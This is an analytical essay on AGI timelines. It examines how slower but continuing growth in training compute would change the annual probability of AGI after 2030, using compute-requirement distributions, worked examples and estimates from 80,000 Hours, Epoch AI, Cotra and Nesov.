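# Whether slower but steady compute growth removes the predicted drop in the annual probability of AGI after 2030

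## The claim that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Many forecasters tie its arrival to computing power, because AI models have improved as developers trained them with more of it. This link leads to the argument that AGI has a good chance of arriving by about 2030, but that if it doesn't, the wait may be long. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. No industry can keep that up for long, and once growth slows, the annual chance of AGI should drop.

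One objection is that compute growth will slow but not stop. If compute still grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year through the 2030s, developers will keep reaching untried scales. The probability of AGI that seemed to vanish after 2030 may then have moved to later years.

### Compute, algorithms and orders of magnitude

*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train one AI model. *Compute stock* is all the AI computing capacity installed at a given time, whether its owners use it for training, experiments or serving customers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in its article *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, revised October 2026) that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and compute stock about threefold. Training compute has grown faster because companies have given training runs a rising share of their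 machines.

Because this growth compounds, forecasters count it in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth by a factor of g in a year adds log10(g) OOMs. Fourfold annual growth adds 0.60 OOMs a year, so one OOM takes about 1.7 years.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that it cuts the compute needed tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. With training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or by 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

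OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4, from 2023, beat most high schoolers at college entrance exams. Todd estimates that GPT-4 used about 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. That is 5.5 orders of magnitude, or about five years' growth at twelvefold a year. He expects developers to be able to make a second jump of that size by around 2028.

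### Uncertainty about compute rather than dates

Someone with no idea when AGI will come might give every year the same small chance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think similarly and considered it a fallacy to single out this decade as special. He explained why he changed his mind in "It's this decade or bust", a June 2024 addendum to the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI takes, so forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute and derive the dates from that.

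The *compute requirement* is the unknown amount of compute at which AGI becomes possible, and a forecaster's *requirement distribution* is the set of probabilities they assign to its possible values. Forecasters were arguing in these terms before Aschenbrenner wrote. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo attributed a good part of his disagreement with Ajeya Cotra to his "training compute requirements distribution" being a few orders of magnitude lower than hers.

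Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still use this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they estimate the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder", a narrower milestone than AGI. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They first estimated the requirement from the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, then added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one on revenue. They call the weaknesses of their original method "huge", which suggests that such requirements can only be estimated loosely.

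If the uncertainty is about how many OOMs of effective compute AGI requires, the probability of AGI in a given period depends on how many OOMs developers cross in it. Situational Awareness projects that they will cross about 5 in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 over the decade. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even in its heyday. A hypothetical forecaster who spreads all her probability evenly over the next 15 OOMs would, at Aschenbrenner's pace, put two-thirds of it in one decade. She would favor the 2020s only because developers cross most of those OOMs then.

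Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s because he thought the gains behind the fast growth could happen only once. Companies might build clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but after that spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. (At that rate, spending takes about 116 years to grow tenfold.) Chip designers have made large gains by specialising hardware for AI and using less precise number formats, but they will run out of such changes. Algorithmic research will slow once most of the talented people who could do it are already doing it. He called this last point the most uncertain, and expected no hard limit on algorithmic research.

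Aschenbrenner wrote that reasonable people can disagree about the median date for AGI, but that the single most likely year should fall late this decade or so. This implies that the yearly probability of AGI falls after that peak, but leaves open how much of the total probability lies beyond it. By AGI, he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to the usual definition but focuses on one profession.

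### Why growth should slow around 2030

Todd's article states the argument most fully. Its premise is that AI has progressed because its inputs have grown fast. Training compute has grown fourfold a year through higher spending (2.5-fold), faster chips (1.3-fold) and chips better adapted to AI work (another 1.3-fold). The research workforce has also grown, with OpenAI going from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025.

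The record since then supports the premise. Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reports that the four methods he had expected to keep working all did: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and software that turns models into agents. When his numbers were wrong, they were mostly too low. In August 2025, for example, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% in September 2026.

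This success is little evidence of what will happen when inputs slow, since they have not slowed yet. It also shows that an OOM does not always produce the same amount of progress. The length of task that models can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures in human working time, doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four since, although pretraining runs have grown more slowly than before. 80,000 Hours attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so its share can no longer rise much and its compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.

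The next premise is that the growth of inputs runs into limits between about 2028 and 2032. Todd goes through four of them.

- **Money.** Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could, in 2028, train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. A further hundredfold would cost trillions.
- **Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes all the leading AI chips, and they already fill about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which in turn need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML.
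- **Power.** At current sales, AI chips would draw 4% or more of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would need 40%.
- **People.** If steady algorithmic progress needs a research workforce that doubles every one to three years, the supply of talent eventually runs out.

Each of these involves a rising share. AI chip production grew faster than total chip production by taking capacity from mobile phones, and training compute grew faster than the compute stock by taking machines from other uses. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this kind of growth must end even if demand continues. Part of the slowdown could occur without a shortage, if training's share of the stock stopped rising. Training compute would then grow threefold a year instead of fourfold, and effective compute ninefold instead of twelvefold.

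The date when compute growth slows is much less certain than the slowdown itself. 80,000 Hours concedes that trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for power plants and chip factories on a scale that looks implausible today. How far growth falls matters more for the argument than the exact year the slowdown starts.

### What is supposed to fall

The conclusion concerns the *annual probability* of AGI, which is the chance, judged from today, that AGI arrives in a particular year. The *conditional annual probability* is the chance that it arrives in a particular year given that it has not arrived before. Todd uses the conditional form when he writes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research has not appeared before 2028–2032, the annual probability of its discovery "decreases substantially".

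Todd's milestone there is AI that can contribute to AI research, rather than AGI itself. He cares about it because it might set off a feedback loop that removes the limits on growth. Read literally, this milestone has already been passed. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who estimate that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. Todd's sentence makes sense only if "contributing" means speeding up progress noticeably, which the same forecasters associate with something like a twentyfold speedup in coding. Todd then charts the probability of AGI itself, so his argument shifts slightly from one milestone to the other.

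Both versions of the article follow that sentence with the same qualification: "Progress won't suddenly halt — it'll slow more gradually." So the argument's main author has expected since March 2025 that compute growth will taper, as the objection says, and he still concludes that the annual probability falls.

While that core stayed the same, much of the rest of Todd's argument changed between March 2025 and October 2026. In March 2025 he thought that training runs costing trillions would require AI either to become a top military priority or to be earning trillions already. By October 2026 leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and he thought that on current trends they could earn trillions within one to three years. Money now looked like a more distant limit and chip production a nearer one, whereas in the first version TSMC could still comfortably make five times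 as many AI chips. Todd also added a third scenario to his original two, which were AGI by around 2030 or a slowdown. In the new scenario, progress slows from about 2029 but the decisive systems still arrive in the early 2030s. This partly concedes the objection, because a gradual slowdown should produce a large middle scenario.

The revision estimates a milder slowdown. The first version assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would grow by just 50% a year, and concluded that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That figure is roughly right if effective compute as a whole grows by 50% a year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leap takes less than eight years. In the revision, two years of progress would take between five and seven years if growth in both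 compute and researchers slows dramatically, and 2.25-fold growth gives about six.

### The objection from continued growth

If AGI needs a particular amount of compute and developers have not reached it when growth slows, the slowdown only delays when they reach it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. OpenAI's compute stock, worth over $15 billion, has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result, which would move the cluster to around 2035. The slowdown would therefore delay whatever chance of AGI comes with that cluster by about five years.

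The objection is stronger if some obstacles can be overcome with time as well as with compute. 80,000 Hours lists several candidates. For example, AI might need years of real-world data that only wide deployment can supply, or innovation might depend on learning by doing across the whole economy. Todd thinks most such bottlenecks "seem eventually surmountable", though they could push AGI into the late 2030s. If that is right, a decade of slow growth would bring AGI closer than the added compute alone suggests, because some bottlenecks would also ease with time.

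But slow growth could also be worth less. Todd expects researchers to keep finding new methods, as they found reinforcement learning for reasoning, *as long as* compute and talent keep rising. He also thinks slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for experiments. Effective compute would then grow more slowly because both compute and algorithms would improve more slowly. Much of the dispute is about which of these effects is larger.

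The rest of it is confusion between three questions, which a made-up example can separate. Suppose a forecaster spreads 30 percentage points of probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in a certain range of compute requirements. Developers would get through the range in three years with fast growth and ten years with slower growth, with everything else the same.

The annual probability falls from 10 percentage points a year to 3. The objection explains this fall and gives no reason to doubt it, since probability that moves to later years has to leave the earlier ones.

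In this example, the annual probability of AGI falls by 70%, but only because growth is assumed to slow by that much. A milder slowdown would produce a smaller drop. If compute stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the annual probability would fall to zero. The argument's claim that AGI might come "much later" depends on the size of the drop, which can't be determined just from the general point that growth will continue.

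The objection is right that slower growth does not reduce the total chance of ever reaching AGI, so long as growth continues. In the example, the forecaster's 30 points are all still there after ten years. Compute that grows steadily, even at 1.3-fold a year, eventually passes any finite requirement. But if the growth rate itself keeps shrinking towards zero, compute can level off below some ceiling, and the total chance then falls by whatever probability the forecaster had placed above that ceiling. In Todd's longest scenario, which comes close to this, the economy cannot produce enough compute to reach the decisive systems any time soon, and apart from a lot of automation the world looks fairly normal for decades.

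## How annual probability depends on the orders of magnitude added each year

The example of the forecaster with 30 percentage points to spread is one case of a general rule, which assumes that AGI becomes possible at some fixed amount of compute and that developers build it as soon as they have that much. The arrival date then depends only on how much compute AGI requires and how fast compute grows towards that amount.

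Let C(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the compute available in year t, so that C goes up by 1 with each order of magnitude (OOM). Let F(c) be the probability, in a forecaster's requirement distribution, that the requirement is c or less. Then:

Probability of AGI by year t = F(C(t))

The annual probability is what this gains in a year, F(C(t + 1)) − F(C(t)). When a year's growth is small next to the width of the distribution, the gain is roughly:

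Annual probability ≈ f(C) × dC/dt

Here f, the *density*, is the slope of F. It is the number of percentage points the forecaster puts on each OOM near the current level. dC/dt is the number of OOMs developers add in a year. If she puts 5 points on the next OOM and developers cross 0.6 of it this year, AGI has a 3% chance of arriving this year.

To get the conditional annual probability, she divides by 1 − F(C), which is the probability she had given to requirements above everything tried so far:

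Conditional annual probability ≈ f(C) × dC/dt ÷ (1 − F(C))

If that remainder is 50%, the same 3 points become 6%.

Epoch AI's 2023 model applies the first equation by simulation. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if widely used. Each run randomly draws a compute requirement and growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. Transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement, and its probability by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

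Epoch AI's model gave a cumulative probability of 10% by 2025, 50% by 2029, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. This is an average increase of 10 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2029, 1.4 points a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.1 points a year after that. Both terms of the formula contribute to the fall in the annual increase. Growth slows because Epoch AI capped spending at a share of world output and limited total algorithmic gains. The probability density also falls once developers have passed the most likely requirements.

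The equations treat C(t) as known, but nobody knows when growth will slow. A forecaster therefore has to average over possible paths, which spreads the drop in annual probability over several years but doesn't reduce its eventual size.

### Growth factors as orders of magnitude

The simplest distribution for the compute AGI requires is an even spread, which assigns the same probability to each order of magnitude (OOM) within some range. The annual probability of AGI then falls in proportion to the OOMs added each year. The table compares several growth rates with today's fourfold annual growth.

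| Growth in compute per year | OOMs added per year | Years per OOM | Fall in annual probability, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.60 | 1.7 | none |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 2-fold | 0.30 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 0.18 | 5.7 | 71% |
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 8.8 | 81% |

Slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the annual probability of AGI, and slowing it to 1.3-fold cuts the probability by about four-fifths. The phrase "growth will continue at 1.3- to 2-fold" therefore covers annual probabilities that differ by up to a factor of 2.6. Progress through the orders of magnitude would be 2 to 5.3 times slower than now, which fits the "slow slog" that Situational Awareness predicted.

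These percentages hold for effective compute only if algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as training compute. If it slows less, the falls are smaller.

The formula counts the fifth year of 1.3-fold growth as only 0.11 OOMs, even though developers would add more compute that year in absolute terms than they did in the last year of fourfold growth. To give that year more weight, a forecaster would have to spread her forecast evenly over raw amounts of compute, which would put 90% of her probability in the top OOM of whatever range she chose. I know of no published forecast with that distribution.

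### Where broad distributions came from

A requirement distribution is *broad* if it covers so many OOMs that no single one holds much of the probability. The best-known example is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Open Philanthropy report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much training compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. She based her estimate on several comparisons with biology, weighted by how plausible she found each.

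| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a human child | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model, with each data point covering a brief stretch of experience | 20% |
| Genome | Data needs scale with the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but each data point covers hours or days | 30% |
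| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but each data point covers months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any of the hypotheses predicts | 10% |

The neural-network hypotheses have median requirements between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds of history by about 10^25 FLOP per second across all the animals alive at once, which gives 10^41 FLOP. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for the game-playing system AlphaStar. She also reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, because companies would probably have paid for a run that size already if it were enough.

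The gap between AlphaStar's compute and evolution's is 18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). As a rough illustration, spreading Cotra's 90 percentage points of probability evenly over that range gives 5 points per OOM. Fourfold annual compute growth would then add 3 points a year, and 1.3-fold growth would add about 0.6.

Cotra's model, the best-known forecast of this kind, already assumed that compute growth would slow but continue. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she had hardware prices, spending and algorithms each improve exponentially and then level off. Compute per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, and spending on one training run could rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP, which she assumed would grow by about 3% a year. Once spending reaches that ceiling, these figures imply that training compute grows about 1.36-fold a year, near the bottom of the range that the objection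 proposes.

Cotra's median date fell in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), called her premises impressively correct but her conclusion twenty years too late. He attributed the error mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, or 0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year, whereas 80,000 Hours now puts the rate at 0.5 OOMs a year. In the formula, this is an error in dC/dt, and it doesn't show whether her requirement distribution was right.

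In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement distribution but replaced her compute inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. This gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly. Their views on compute growth can't explain the gap, since the 35% already includes them. They must have doubted the requirement distribution, or the assumption that enough compute brings AI of this kind at all.

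### Why fast growth favours the near term

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised on later models of this kind, made much the same argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner. He thought AGI was very unlikely to need less compute than a tiny fraction of an insect's brain, and that developers could surely do better than brute-force evolution. Between those extremes, he would have started by spreading probability almost evenly across orders of magnitude, putting weight on 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations alike.

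He thought the scale-up under way would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in about ten years, so he gave roughly even odds that AGI would arrive in that period, assuming it ever arrives. He took the rapid progress of language models at the time as further support.

According to Shulman's history of computing, the compute used in machine learning had grown by perhaps 24 OOMs since 1952, with a little more than half of that before 2010. So growth before 2010 averaged about 0.2 OOMs (1.6-fold) a year. A taper to between 1.3- and 2-fold a year would return growth to roughly that pace.

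Slower compute growth would not return the annual probability of AGI to the level of those earlier decades, because the probability per order of magnitude has changed too. Early researchers were working with amounts of compute that almost nobody now thinks could have been enough for AGI. Developers in the 2030s would add orders of magnitude at a similar pace, but in a range where AGI is much more plausible. The objection is right about this, but it compares the 2030s with the 1980s, while the predicted drop is relative to the late 2020s.

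In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu counted a few large capabilities that AI gained over the previous decade, such as complex games and then language, and estimated that AI gained about one for every three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. Three OOMs take about five years at fourfold annual growth, ten years at twofold and 26 years at 1.3-fold. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs several more such capabilities will put more of her probability at higher amounts of compute, where a taper in growth delays AGI the most. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a related point from Erdil, that past breakthroughs relied on nine OOMs of growth in a decade, which would take 30 years at twofold annual growth.

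### Even spreads, bell curves and requirements out of reach

Few people would spread their probability exactly evenly, though an even spread is convenient. Three hypothetical forecasters illustrate how much the shape of the distribution matters. Each puts 40% of her probability below the level of compute at which growth slows.

- The first uses an even spread, with 40 points on the 8 OOMs before the slowdown and 60 on the 12 after it.
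- The second uses a bell curve over OOMs with a standard deviation of 4 OOMs.
- The third agrees with the first up to 4 OOMs past the slowdown, but thinks the last 40 points belong to requirements that developers will never reach.

| Requirement distribution | Density at the slowdown (points per OOM) | Annual probability at 4-fold growth | At 2-fold | At 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 5.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
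| Bell curve | 9.7 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Large share out of reach | 5.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The annual probability differs between rows, but the proportional drop is the same in each. There is no reason to expect the probability density to jump exactly where growth slows, so if the slowdown is sudden, the annual probability initially falls by the same factor as the orders of magnitude added each year. How it changes after that depends on the shape of the density.

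For the even spread, the annual probability stays at its new level until developers have crossed the whole range. The bell curve's density rises by only 3% over about one more OOM, then declines for good. In the last case, the annual probability stays at 1.5% for about 13 years of twofold annual growth, then falls to zero.

Slower growth also skews the distribution of dates, even when the distribution over OOMs is symmetrical. Compute crosses the OOMs before the slowdown in a few years and takes decades to cross those after it. This is consistent with a comment on Astral Codex Ten that in every AGI forecast the commenter had seen, the most likely year came before the median year.

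### When the annual probability would not drop

For the annual probability to hold steady, density has to rise by the same factor by which the OOMs added per year fall:

Density after the slowdown ÷ density before it = OOMs per year before ÷ OOMs per year after

At twofold growth the density must double. At 1.5-fold it must rise 3.4 times, and at 1.3-fold 5.3 times.

If compute growth slows gradually, the probability of AGI per OOM has some OOMs over which to rise and offset the slowdown, but not many. Suppose the OOMs added per year decline linearly over four years, as annual compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold. Developers add 1.8 OOMs in that time, so the probability per OOM must double within 1.8 OOMs to keep the annual probability from falling. If growth falls to 1.3-fold instead, they add 1.4 OOMs, and the probability per OOM must rise more than fivefold within that range.

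The annual probability must then stay high, which uses up the remaining probability quickly. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance before the slowdown, including 10 points in the last year of fast growth. At 10 points a year, her remaining 60 points would run out in six years. If compute grows 1.3-fold a year, it grows less than fivefold in that time, so she would have to be certain that AGI needs no more than five times the compute available when growth slowed. If compute doubled each year instead, the limit would be 64 times, or 1.8 OOMs, which is still only a tenth of the range Cotra considered.

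The condition is easier to meet for someone who expected only 3 percentage points a year to begin with. At that rate, her 60 points last 20 years, during which twofold annual growth adds 6 OOMs. She can avoid a drop by putting 10 points on each of those OOMs and 5 on each earlier one. This distribution isn't narrow, but its density has to double exactly where growth slows, and she would need a reason for placing the step there.

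A bell curve's density is highest at the centre, so the annual probability can regain its old level only if the density there is high enough compared with the density at the point of the slowdown. If growth slows to twofold a year, that point must lie at least 1.18 standard deviations below the centre, which means the forecaster put no more than 12% of her probability below it. If growth slows to 1.3-fold a year, the point must lie at least 1.82 standard deviations below the centre, with no more than 3.4% of her probability below it. These limits do not depend on the width of the curve. Anyone who uses a bell curve and gives AGI a good chance of arriving by 2030 will therefore predict a drop that never reverses.

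Cotra's own distribution supports the objection a little more. The jump beyond GPT-4 that Todd expects by around 2028 would bring effective compute to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the median for the short-horizon hypothesis. She put the most weight on medium horizons, which require more compute. The probability per OOM was therefore probably still rising at that point, so part of the drop in annual probability would reverse as compute kept growing. But that would require several OOMs of growth, each taking between 3 and 9 years.

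The best argument against a drop is that forecasters can now extrapolate measured trends in what AI can do, as Lifland and colleagues did, instead of relying on a broad prior based on comparisons with brains and evolution. 80,000 Hours extrapolates to a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. Someone who trusts such trends might reasonably concentrate their probability of AGI within a few orders of magnitude of that point.

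However, a narrow distribution prevents a drop only if its peak lies just past the slowdown. If the peak lies before the slowdown, the drop is steeper than under an even spread. Growth slows because of limits on chip factories and power plants, which have no obvious connection to how much compute AGI needs. A forecaster who is unsure of the peak's location by even an order of magnitude or two has to average over both cases, which flattens the peak again.

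### Why the conditional probability can recover

When growth slows, the conditional annual probability falls by the same factor as the unconditional one, because F(C) doesn't change at that moment. Afterwards the conditional probability can rise relative to the unconditional one, because each year without AGI rules out some of the possible compute requirements and the forecaster divides by the smaller probability that remains.

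With the bell curve above, fourfold annual compute growth gives a 5.8% annual probability of AGI, or 9.7% conditional on AGI not having arrived already. Slowing to twofold growth halves both. About 13 years later, the unconditional probability has fallen further, to 2.4%, but the conditional probability is back at 9.7% because only 24% of the original probability remains. With the even spread, the unconditional probability stays at 1.5% after the slowdown, while the conditional probability takes 20 years to rise from 2.5% to its earlier 5%.

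This recovery depends on compute growth slowing only mildly and on the compute requirement being within reach. At 1.3-fold annual growth, the recovery would take more than a century under the bell-curve forecast and about 85 years under the even-spread forecast. For the forecaster who puts a 40% probability on the requirement being out of reach, the probability that AGI has not yet arrived can never fall below 40%. At twofold growth, that forecaster's conditional annual probability rises from 2.5% to at most 3.8%, then drops to zero.

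80,000 Hours' rough odds from October 2026 show the same pattern. Todd put 40% on transformative AI arriving in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. If the first period covers the three years to the end of 2029 and the second covers the next six, the annual probability falls 62%, from about 13 percentage points to 5. The conditional annual probability falls only 30%, from about 16% to 11%. Todd warns that the odds can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the exact sizes of these drops mean little.

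Both figures describe the same forecast, but someone deciding today how to divide effort between the late 2020s and the 2030s needs the unconditional one. The conditional figure would be the one to use in 2032 if AGI had not arrived, although by then people would have learned more from the wait than just that the requirement is above a certain level.

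## How far compute growth is expected to slow

Published estimates of compute growth after the slowdown range from 1.25-fold to more than twofold a year. Forecasters disagree to some extent, but much of the spread arises because they measure different things, such as chips, electricity or dollars. In terms of computing power, most estimates lie between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold a year.

### What forecasters are measuring

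Even for a single set of machines, the growth rate depends on what is measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, their power requirements every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. Performance grew fastest because newer chips do more calculations per watt and per dollar.

The table shows recent growth in the quantities that come up most often. The spending figure is from the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The others are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (last updated in November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

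| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4-fold, 2023–2025 |
| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3-fold, 2023–2025 |
| World compute stock | about 3-fold in 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | 1.75-fold expected in 2026 |

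These figures are more consistent than they look. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending that grows 1.75-fold a year buys about 2.6 times as much computing power each year. That is close to the measured growth in chip sales. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so its chips did about a third more calculation per watt each year. A forecast in gigawatts therefore needs a correction of about a third per year to be comparable with a forecast of computing power.

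Growth in chip sales also indicates how fast the total stock of chips will grow. If the stock triples in one year and sales then keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows 2.7-fold the next year and 2.6-fold the year after, ignoring retired chips. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so sales growth has already slowed once.

### Why training runs can outgrow the stock only for a while

A training run uses some share of the world's compute stock for some length of time. This gives a simple identity:

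Growth in training compute = growth in stock × growth in the run's share of it × growth in the run's length

If the stock grows threefold and runs stay the same length, training compute can grow fourfold only if the share grows 1.33-fold a year.

In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that training compute would have grown only 2.5- to 3-fold a year if training runs had not become longer. They expected longer runs to contribute less in future, because a company that starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, and because a finished model still needs a lot of work before release. They still expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, about 1,000 times the largest at the time, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects the same thousandfold increase by extending current trends, at a cost of hundreds of billions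 of dollars.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, separates growth in the world's stock of compute from growth in the leading company's share of it. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and the share 1.5-fold, which together give 3.4-fold annual growth in that company's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's.

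Compute for a single training run has more room to grow than a company's total compute. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). A draft of the *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives the AI Futures Project's newest forecast for all AI compute worldwide that year as 300 GW. The largest run would then use only 1–5% of the total. Companies need the rest for customers and experiments, but they could move some of it into training, which makes it harder to predict when growth in training compute will slow.

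Once shares stop rising, fourfold growth requires companies to buy four times as much computing power each year as the year before. At current rates of chip improvement, their spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI capital spending will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

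### Estimates for the 2030s

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) started from what one company can spend on one training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A site under construction in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing power of GPT-4's system. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year, with about 1.4-fold coming from better performance per dollar and the rest from bigger budgets.

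At the pace Nesov measured, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the first figure borderline plausible and thought nobody would pay the second unless AI had become far more capable by then. If budgets stop growing at $140 billion, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, from better chips. The compute of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take between 22 and 23 years, until about 2050.

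A commenter on the essay estimated growth by counting chips instead. Over the next few years, the commenter expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year, AI chip production 1.65-fold and the share of chips in the largest run 1.5-fold, for a total of about 3.3-fold. Once AI has taken over the spare factory capacity, the commenter thought production might grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, while the share stops growing, for a total of 1.56-fold. The commenter also suggested that chip designers' profit margins would shrink, so the same money would buy more. Nesov replied that even removing the avoidable margins would be a one-time saving of less than three of the 22 years.

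Nesov accepted that spending would rise somewhat. The largest technology companies of 2025 could invest three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com bubble. He assumed that spending would triple by 2050 and that one system could use two years' budget, which together raise spending per system about 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives a rate of about 1.55-fold a year. The two roughly agreed on that rate for 2028 to 2045, which means the second 2,000-fold increase would come five years earlier.

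His spending limit has held up less well than his growth rate. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, which makes a $140 billion system in 2028 look much more plausible. A higher limit would delay the slowdown, so it would start from a larger amount of compute. The 1.4-fold growth rate afterwards would stay the same because it depends only on chip progress.

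80,000 Hours reaches a similar number from the supply of chipmaking equipment. Todd thinks that even if ASML makes as many lithography machines as it can, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power grows 56% a year, which he rounds to 50%.

Epoch AI's lead-time model, which delays a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to 2035, implies faster growth than it first appears to. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and $300 billion of compute might require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next step therefore wait longer each time.

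If spending rises from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, it grows about 1.5-fold a year on average. Epoch AI's starting rate of 2.2-fold is also for spending, and comes from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion in a year. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, computing power grows about 2.1-fold a year.

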